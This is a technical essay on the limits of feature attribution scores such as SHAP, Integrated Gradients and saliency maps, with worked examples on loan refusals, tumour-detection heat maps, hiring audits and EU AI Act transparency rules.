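Completeness requires all three scores to be 2, because the only feature must account for the whole change in output from the baseline. But if the feature rises slightly above 3, the output falls in the first model, does not change in the second and rises in the third. "The feature scored +2 against a baseline of 0" and "Raising the feature would raise the output" are both meaningful, but the first statement is true of all three models and the second is true only of the third model. The invariance test therefore doesn't justify inferring one meaningful statement from another.

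A score of zero also does not show that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. The model $\min(x,\ 3-x)$ returns 0 both at $x = 3$ and at the baseline $x = 0$, so the feature scores 0, yet lowering it from 3 to 2 raises the output to 1.

A positive attribution does not show that increasing the feature would increase the model's output, although *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* explains that with a positive attribution the feature "generally increases the output of the model". Even in the bank's linear model, where more debt always lowers the output, the declined applicant's debt scores +1.2 against somebody who owes 50 thousand dollars. The score is positive because she owes 20 thousand dollars less. Dividing the score by the difference in debt recovers the slope, 1.2/(−20) = −0.06 per thousand dollars.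 In a nonlinear model, the same division gives only an average slope over the distance to the baseline.

### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove how general the problem is. Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model shows when one feature moves within a distance $\delta$ of its actual value, for example whether the output rises or falls. The user sees only the scores for this input and may apply any rule to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. The theorem has four conditions:

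- The attribution method satisfies completeness.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that show either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size usually qualify.
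- The baseline, or part of the reference group, lies outside the neighbourhood. One training example that differs by more than $\delta$ on the feature is enough.

Call the two behaviours "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the user's lowest chance of a correct answer over all the rising models, and sensitivity is the lowest chance over all the falling ones. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

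Somebody who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets exactly 1.

The proof works like the table above, using a model that depends on only one feature. By linearity and completeness, that feature's score is the output at the input minus the average output over the reference cases, and every other feature scores zero. We can choose any behaviour for the model near the input, then adjust its slope further away until the average output, and therefore the score, takes any value we choose. A model that rises near the input and one that falls there can therefore have identical scores, so any rule based on the scores must answer "rising" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is right with probability $q$ about the rising model and $1-q$ about the falling one.

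This theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores of methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey later misdescribed it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, as Bilodeau and colleagues show in an appendix.

The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that the scores can't be guaranteed to beat random guessing for every model in the class, but they may still be informative about many of them. If the bank's model is known to be linear, the class is much smaller and the theorem doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover SHAP with conditional averages, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there.

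They add a result about averages, for models of the form $ax^n - x$ at the input $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Let $n = 2$, and let the reference values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. The slope at 1 is $2a - 1$, which is positive when $a$ exceeds ½. The score is $a/4 - 1$, which is positive only when $a$ exceeds 4. The two signs disagree for about 31% of the models. This error rate is lower than a coin flip's, but about the same as that of always answering "falling" without looking at the score.

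The plain gradient is better than complete and linear methods at one narrow task, determining whether the output is sensitive to the feature in a small enough neighbourhood. The gradient depends only on the model's behaviour in that neighbourhood, whereas the scores of a complete and linear method also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline, however small the neighbourhood is.

### Eight datasets

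A theorem about all possible networks might not matter for the ones people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three standard image collections. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. They used these outputs to determine whether raising the feature produces a higher average output than lowering it, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer the same two questions from the attribution scores, using 40 different cut-offs.

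SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

Part of the poor result comes from how the experiment used the scores. For the first question, a score above the cut-off counted as "raising the feature raises the output", whether the feature was above or below its baseline. This rule fails for linear models too, as in the example of the bank's debt score. In the tables, Integrated Gradients generally did worse when the baseline was each feature's average (zero after rescaling) than when it was each feature's minimum. We would expect this, because no value lies below the minimum, so the sign of the score then matches the sign of the average slope. Dividing each score by the feature's difference from the baseline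 would have been a fairer test, but the study did not include it. The experiment is good evidence against reading the raw sign as a direction, as many users do, but weaker evidence that the scores contain no information about direction.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding on the question and then running the model on the inputs that answer it. If the declined applicant wants to know whether repaying 5 thousand dollars would get her approved, the bank can run the model with her debt set to 25 thousand. The output is −0.7, so she would still be refused.

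Some questions cover a whole range of values, such as whether any rise of up to $\delta$ in a feature changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$. Suppose we know that the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. A change of $\varepsilon$ can't then appear and vanish at a single point, because the output has to differ from its starting value over a stretch of at least $\varepsilon/L$. If we query the model at $n$ random points in the range, the chance of noticing is at least

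$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

(The paper has $2\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, which overstates the chance when the change peaks at the edge of the range.) With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, eleven queries give a chance of 91%, and there are no false alarms if the output never changes.

The number of queries needed grows rapidly when several features may change together. For ten pixels, such as those of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a 90% chance of success takes roughly 20,000 queries. With the correction, the number can be as high as 22 million if the output changes only in one far corner of the ten-dimensional range. The calculation also requires a value for $L$, which is hard to get for a large network. Direct queries are practical for a specific question about one or two features, but much less so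 for checking whether the output could change at all.

### Scores near zero in clinical trials

*Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, 2021) used health records to study which patients cancer trials could safely admit. The features were a trial's eligibility criteria, each either applied or not. The output was the hazard ratio, the death rate under the new treatment divided by the death rate under the comparison treatment, so a lower ratio means a more effective treatment. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, only 30% of the lung cancer patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria, and relaxing them doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05.

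Liu and colleagues concluded that criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio", and Bilodeau and colleagues use this sentence as their main example of a misreading. Their theorem covers features with a continuous range, so it doesn't strictly apply to a criterion that is either on or off. But the inference fails for a simpler reason. Suppose a trial has two criteria.

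| Criteria applied | None | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard ratio | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Criterion A lowers the ratio by 0.10 on its own and raises it by 0.10 once B applies, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet if a trial applied both criteria and then dropped A, the ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.75.

Some studies still take a value close to 0 to suggest that a criterion has no significant effect. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* does so for nine trials in multiple myeloma, and Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026) do so in *Data-driven trial design* for trials of the drug dupilumab in asthma and in the lung disease COPD. This reading is a mistake, but both studies are protected from it because they then recalculated the treatment effect directly with the shorter list of criteria.

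Removing criteria did change the recalculated effects. In the myeloma trials, removing an average of two criteria changed the hazard ratio by an average of 0.12 in one database and 0.20 in the other. Makgoeng and colleagues kept the criteria with negative Shapley values, 9 of 29 for COPD and 10 of 21 for asthma, and dropped the rest. They report that the ratio of flare-up rates changed by less than 10%, but their results show it falling from 0.51 to 0.35 for COPD (31%) and from 0.48 to 0.43 for asthma (10%). Chance could explain the COPD difference, since the 95% interval before the change was 0.24 to 0.79, but it would be hard to cite the COPD figures as evidence that the dropped criteria had no effect. Some of those criteria had clearly positive scores, so a change was to be expected.

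### Features that make no difference to the prediction

A high attribution score also does not show that the prediction depended on the feature. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed, and irrelevant otherwise. The paper reports that even for very simple classifiers, SHAP can give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones.

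For example, suppose a shop charges members 1 dollar for delivery however they order, and charges non-members nothing online and 4 dollars by phone. The four kinds of customer are equally common, so the average fee is 1.50 dollars. For a member who orders online, membership alone guarantees the 1 dollar fee, so ordering online is irrelevant.

| What we know about the customer | Nothing | Member | Orders online | Both |
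|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fee in dollars | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Membership lowers the expected fee by 0.50 if we learn it first and raises it by 0.50 if we learn it second, so it scores 0. Ordering online scores −0.50. The scores correctly divide the gap between her fee and the average one, but she would be wrong to think that ordering by phone would have cost her more.

The example works only if the fees are amounts of money. Létoffé and colleagues assume that classes are ordered and average the numbers assigned to them. If 0, 1 and 4 were only labels for low, medium and high risk, we could relabel them 0, 1 and 2, and the scores would become +0.25 for membership and −0.25 for ordering online. The irrelevant feature would no longer rank higher, so for merely ordered classes this ranking fails the invariance test and the question of relevance doesn't arise.

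Létoffé and colleagues propose replacing SHAP's value function with ideas from voting power, where a voter's importance depends on how often that vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. For features, a winning coalition is a sufficient set. In the delivery example, such a score gives all the importance to membership. Unlike a SHAP score, it shows which features kept the prediction fixed, so it suits a user who wants to know that.

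### Features unrelated to the outcome

Doctors and scientists often want to learn about a disease as well as the model. When they see a high score, they infer that the feature is related to the outcome. This inference assumes that the attribution method has what Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature it gives a significantly nonzero score is statistically associated with what the model was trained to predict. Shapley values, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the gradient do not have this property.

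The reason is that a good model may use one feature to remove noise from another. In their simplest example, the outcome $Y$ and a feature $X_2$ are independent, and the other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model adds the two features, which cancels $X_2$ and recovers $Y$ exactly. If $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 3$, then $X_1 = -2$, and with a baseline of zero the scores for $X_1$ and $X_2$ are −2 and 3. $X_2$ has the larger score even though it carries no information about the outcome by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

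Haufe and colleagues suggest the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. If normal pressure is 100 plus half the patient's age, a model could output the excess over that value. An 80-year-old with a pressure of 140 and a 40-year-old with a pressure of 120 both have normal pressure for their age, so both get an output of 0. Relative to the 40-year-old, the 80-year-old's blood pressure scores +20 and their age scores −20, as if old age protected people from the disease.

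An age score of −20 therefore doesn't support any claim about who gets ill, so such scores shouldn't be used for scientific discovery or for choosing treatments. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* also points out that a doctor who knows age is unrelated to the disease may see its large score and wrongly distrust a sound model. The problem extends to nonlinear models. *XAI-TRIS* found that attribution methods for nonlinear image classifiers did worse when background pixels were correlated with each other, which creates suppressors.

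Haufe and colleagues also argue that a high score for a protected attribute doesn't necessarily show that the model "uses" it. Whether that's right depends on what "uses" means. The model in the example does take age into account, because its output changes if somebody alters the age on the form and leaves the blood pressure alone. That matters to an auditor enforcing a ban on the attribute. But the model doesn't treat age as a sign of disease, which matters to an auditor who suspects prejudice against old people.

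Deleting features and measuring the change in accuracy won't identify a suppressor, because the predictions get worse without it. Identifying one requires examining the data. Haufe and colleagues favour methods that relate the model's output to each feature separately, which correctly assign no attribution to the suppressor $X_2$ in their examples.

### Randomizing the weights

An older, much weaker requirement is that scores should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. The maps from the gradient and from Grad-CAM changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative signals on the way back, hardly did. A map that looks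 the same for a trained network and a randomised one can't support a claim about what the network learned in training.

Critics later disputed the test's design. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the results reflected the chosen image tasks more than the methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers' strong activations in place, which limits how much even a good method's map should change. They also showed that uninformative maps can pass easily; a method that returned fresh noise for every network would do very well. So passing the test doesn't show that a score is correct, and how much a failure counts against a method depends on how much the map should have changed.

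### The question that scores answer

A defender of attribution can reply that most of these results show the scores failing at something they were never meant to do. This reply relies on Sarpong and Commey's distinction between dividing a prediction among features and finding out what would happen if someone intervened on a feature. They regard confusing the two as a major source of misinterpretation.

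The reply is largely right. In all three one-feature models at the start, a score of 2 is the exact difference between the output at 3 and the output at 0. The score therefore also gives the effect of one hypothetical change: setting the feature back to 0 would lower the output by 2. In an additive model, such as the bank's, this holds for every feature separately.

When features interact, an attribution score no longer describes the effect of a single change. Criterion A's score of zero is the correct average of two effects, −0.10 and +0.10. The score can help explain why this trial's hazard ratio differs from that of a trial without criteria, but anyone deciding whether to drop A while keeping B has to calculate the second effect, +0.10, separately.

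The defence doesn't justify how people advertise and use the methods. Bilodeau and colleagues cite studies that use SHAP or Integrated Gradients to decide which features to adjust for the sake of fairness, and the trial researchers used Shapley values to choose eligibility criteria. Both groups treated the scores as answers to "what if" questions.

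## How an overseer should word a claim

An auditor, regulator or safety reviewer usually meets attribution scores in somebody else's sentence, such as "the model relies mainly on income". The reviewer can check it in six steps:

1. Write the claim as a full sentence that could turn out to be false.
2. If the claim is about what would happen if a feature changed, leave the scores aside and run the model on the changed input.
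3. Otherwise, add the model version, the class and output scale, the baseline, the list of features and the method.
4. Redescribe the model in ways that should not matter, and see whether the sentence is still true.
5. Add a margin of error if the scores are estimates, and retrain if the claim covers more than the model at hand.
6. Weaken the sentence to the part that survived.

The fourth step needs a list of redescriptions, and some of them apply only to certain claims.

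| Redescription | When to apply it | What often fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change a feature's unit or zero point, and convert the baseline too | Always | Rankings by gradient; most statements about gradient times input |
| Replace a feature with its logarithm or another one-to-one recoding | If nothing favours the original coding | Sizes of Integrated Gradients scores |
| Add the same quantity to every logit | For any softmax classifier | Scores for a single logit |
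| Multiply the output by a positive constant | If the output's unit is arbitrary | Thresholds |
| Apply an increasing curve to the output | If only the order of outputs matters | Ratios and shares; some rankings and signs |
| Replace debt with income minus debt, or split it into parts | If the claim doesn't name its features | Signs and rankings |

A reviewer can do much of this without computing anything. For example, a reviewer who knows that a report uses baseline Shapley values can skip the first two rows, because one-to-one recodings never change those scores.

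A reviewer can repair a sentence that fails by naming the choice it depends on, as in "debt lowered the log-odds by 1.2", or by weakening the claim, such as by giving a ranking instead of a ratio. Naming the choice helps only if the reader has a reason to care about it. For example, "Credit history has the larger slope when we count in years" is meaningful but not very useful.

Reviewers also receive reports that contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey propose checking first that both attribution methods explain the same output for the same features, then comparing baselines and value functions, and then measuring each method's approximation error. No one should report that the methods disagree unless all of these match.

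### The main reason for a declined loan

American lenders must follow Regulation B (the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*). Its rule on refusals, quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, requires the principal reasons to be specific. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or cite its internal policies. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the lender may send the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to obtain them. They also say the official interpretations describe choosing reasons by comparing the applicant with either applicants at or slightly above the passing score or all applicants.

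The bank's typical successful applicant fits neither description. Her log-odds are 1.5, well above the cut-off of 0. Suppose the applicants who just passed on average earn $50,000, owe $20,000 and have three years of credit history, which gives log-odds of 0.1. The declined applicant's scores are then as follows.

| Compared with | Debt | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| The typical successful applicant | −1.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
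| The average of those who just passed | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| The average of all applicants | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The interpretations let the bank compare against either group. Debt ranks first against one and income against the other, so the claim "debt was the main reason" depends on which group the bank chooses. Debt and income are the top two in every row, though, so a letter that lists them in no particular order doesn't depend on that choice.

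The order within each row doesn't depend on the output scale, because the model is additive and all three features lowered the output, but it does depend on treating debt as one feature. The scores are exact and the claim is only about the model that refused her, so neither sampling error nor retraining affects the claim.

Before: "Debt was the main reason for the refusal."

The revised statement in the bank's file reads, "Compared with the average of applicants who just passed, total debt lowered this applicant's log-odds of approval by 0.6, income by 0.4 and length of credit history by 0.1. Compared with the average of all applicants, income ranked first and total debt second."

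After, in the letter: "The principal reasons were your total debt and your income."

If she asks how much debt she would have to repay, the bank should run the model with lower debts. With the same income and credit history, the model would have approved her with debts of 13 thousand dollars instead of 30 thousand. Reducing her debts to 20 thousand dollars, the level of those who just passed, would not have been enough, because her log-odds would still have been −0.4.

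The bank also has to define "just passed" carefully. Sudjianto and Burakov define their comparison group as everyone whose log-odds are within a fixed distance of the cut-off. If the bank halves its log-odds and keeps the distance at 0.3, applicants who were up to 0.6 above the cut-off now count as having just passed, so the leading reason can change. A group defined by rank, such as the 500 approved applicants closest to the cut-off, stays the same.

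Grouping features makes a claim more robust but less specific, and Regulation B requires specific reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov score a borrower's card limit, balance and utilization (the balance divided by the limit) as one block, since any two of them determine the third. A high score for the block doesn't show whether the lender's letter to the applicant should mention a high balance or a low limit. One simulated applicant had a balance about twice the comparison group's average and a similar limit, which points to high utilization. The lender needs to make this comparison before giving any of the three features as a reason.

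Even a correct reason can mislead. The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of her file counted against her by 0.40 because the simulated model treats younger files as safer when card use is high. If a letter listed "length of credit history", she would naturally conclude that her history was too short. A few more words in the letter would prevent this.

### A heat map over a tumour

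Suppose a company sells software that finds lung tumours in scans. Its brochure shows a heat map with the bright area on the tumour, captioned "The model looks at the tumour". A hospital's reviewer first has to find out what the colours represent. The map might show absolute scores or only positive ones, and the software might crop it to the lungs or rescale each scan separately. The reviewer also asks for attribution scores for a quantity that doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, such as the log-odds of "tumour".

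Developers often measure how well a heat map overlaps the area a radiologist outlined. Sarpong and Commey warn that this measures agreement with the radiologist, not with the model. A map can match the outline perfectly even if the model relies on something outside it.

Suppose one corner of the scan has a printed label from a clinic that treats many cancer patients, and the software crops the label out of the map. The reviewer treats the tumour and the label as two features, paints over one or both, and runs the model.

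| Left visible | Neither | Tumour only | Label only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of a tumour | −2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The baseline Shapley value is 2 for the tumour and 3 for the label. Both signs and the ranking stay the same on every increasing output scale. But the 2 in the third column matters most to the hospital, because it shows that the model still predicts a tumour when the tumour is painted over.

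Before: "The model looks at the tumour."

The reworded claim would be: "On this scan, the tumour raised the log-odds of 'tumour' by 2 and the corner label raised them by 3, compared with the same scan with both painted over (baseline Shapley values for two regions). When only the tumour was painted over, the model still reported a tumour."

Painting over part of a scan can itself confuse a model. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that performance can fall after such edits solely because the images are unnatural. The reviewer should therefore also paint over healthy areas of the same size. If the output barely changes, the edit itself probably doesn't explain the changes seen when other areas are painted over.

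The caption is also a general claim, and one scan can't support it. A general version would include the number of test scans with tumours and how many of those the model still classified as "tumour" after the edit. A reviewer would only think to paint over the label if they already suspected it, so it helps to know whether the company's heat maps would reveal such a shortcut. Sarpong and Commey describe a test from text classification in which researchers plant a known shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The same test would suit scans, with labels as the planted shortcut.

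### A new version and a protected attribute

A company uses a model to choose which job applicants to interview, and the applicants' sex is one of its features. The average absolute score for sex dropped from 0.20 in version 1 to 0.10 in version 2, so the developers report that version 2 relies half as much on sex. An auditor repeats the comparison on 1,000 applicants, using the same baseline for both versions.

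| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute score for sex, in log-odds | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share of all absolute scores | 20% | 20% |
| Decisions that change if only the recorded sex changes | 60 | 60 |

The developers had only halved all the log-odds, which halves every score but, with the cut-off at 0, changes no decision.

Before: "Version 2 relies less on sex than version 1."

After revision, the claim reads, "When we changed only the recorded sex of 1,000 applicants, each version changed its decision for 60 of them. We found no reduction in the effect of recorded sex on decisions."

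That test changes an applicant's recorded sex and nothing else, so it can produce an unrealistic input, such as a man who attended a women's college. A model may behave differently on such inputs. Sarpong and Commey report that Slack and colleagues used this to build models that discriminate against real people but look harmless under LIME and SHAP, which query the model with artificial combinations of features. The auditor should therefore also compare the decisions for real men and women with similar qualifications. That comparison also covers a version 3 that drops sex from its inputs and infers it from the rest of the application. Its score for sex is zero and changing recorded sex changes none of its decisions, but women may be no better off.

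Caraker and colleagues go further and call audits that use SHAP to detect such indirect discrimination "provably unreliable" when features are correlated, because retraining the model can reverse the audit's conclusion. This matters less when auditing a single deployed model, because its exact SHAP scores stay the same.

Retraining does matter if the developers claim that their new training method reduces the effect of sex. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least five models for checking whether two features really differ in importance. The auditor can adapt their test by training $M$ copies with each method, counting the changed decisions, and calculating

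$$Z = \frac{\bar d_1 - \bar d_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/M}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the average count for a method and $s$ its standard deviation across copies. If the averages are 60 and 48 and both standard deviations are 12, five copies of each give $Z = 1.6$. The usual 5% cut-off for so few copies is about 2.3, so the apparent improvement could be chance. With 25 copies of each, the same averages would give 3.5, and the auditor could accept the claim about the training method.

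### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organizations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 13*). A feature ranking with no stated baseline or output scale would do little to help deployers do this, since they can't tell what it compares. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation techniques among the ways to provide the information Article 13 requires.

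Article 13 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The bank and the employer would have to comply before the maker of the tumour software.

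Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer bases on most Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. "Meaningful" has its everyday sense here, so an explanation could pass the invariance test and still be too technical to satisfy Article 86. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

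It is unclear whether someone refused a loan today can use this right. Article 86 was not postponed, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were postponed, and the amended Article 111 exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterward. Read literally, that exemption also covers Article 86.

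BEUC, the European consumer organization, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, "debt scored −0.6" is a weak explanation because the applicant can't act on it. "With your income and credit history, the model would have approved you with debts of up to 13 thousand dollars" is stronger because she can check her actual debts against the figure and complain if the bank recorded them wrongly.

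### A ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose that every study using attribution scores report ten items, though they don't present the list as an agreed standard. Most of the items help a reviewer complete the sentence, which is the third step of the procedure.

| Item | What to report | Value for checking a claim |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model, output and input | Fixes the class and scale, but accepts a single logit |
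| R2 | Features, grouping and display | Reveals rescaled or cropped maps, but doesn't ask how features are coded |
| R3 | Baseline | Completes the comparison, but needs no reason for the choice |
| R4 | Value function | Separates replacing a feature's value from learning it |
| R5 | Path or sampling of feature sets | Matters when features interact |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied | Can show which redescriptions are safe |
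| R7 | Approximation error and random seeds | Supplies the margin of error |
| R8 | Result of randomizing the weights or labels | Exposes scores that ignore what the model learned |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness or stability | Tests the scores, not a sentence about them |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Warns the reader, but doesn't change the wording |

The two model reports that accompany the checklist show its limits. One describes Integrated Gradients for an image classifier and specifies the blurred baseline, the 200 steps along the path and an integration error below 1%. But the scores explain the raw logit of the predicted class, so they fail the test of a common shift in the logits. The report also doesn't state whether the map shows signed or absolute scores, although this is part of R2.

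The other report explains a credit model's probability of default. Under R7 it states "exact computation; no sampling error", but its baseline is 1,000 cases drawn from the training data. The scores are exact for those cases, but a different draw would give somewhat different scores. The report also warns that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71. A more serious problem is that income is part of the ratio. Replacing the ratio with debt could therefore change income's score and even its sign, as replacing debt with income minus debt did in the bank's model. The fourth step of the procedure would reveal this problem, but the checklist does not require that step.

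Neither report contains a claim to test, because each gives the method for calculating the scores but not the lender's conclusion about the borrower. The checklist also has no item for retraining. Its stability measures concern small changes to the input, and Sarpong and Commey list uncertainty from training as an open problem.

A study could fill most of these gaps by stating the exact wording of its claim, the redescriptions used to check that claim, and the set of models it covers. For the credit report, the claim might be "Compared with these 1,000 borrowers, income raised this applicant's predicted probability of default by 4 percentage points". The check would show whether that is still true when debt replaces the ratio.
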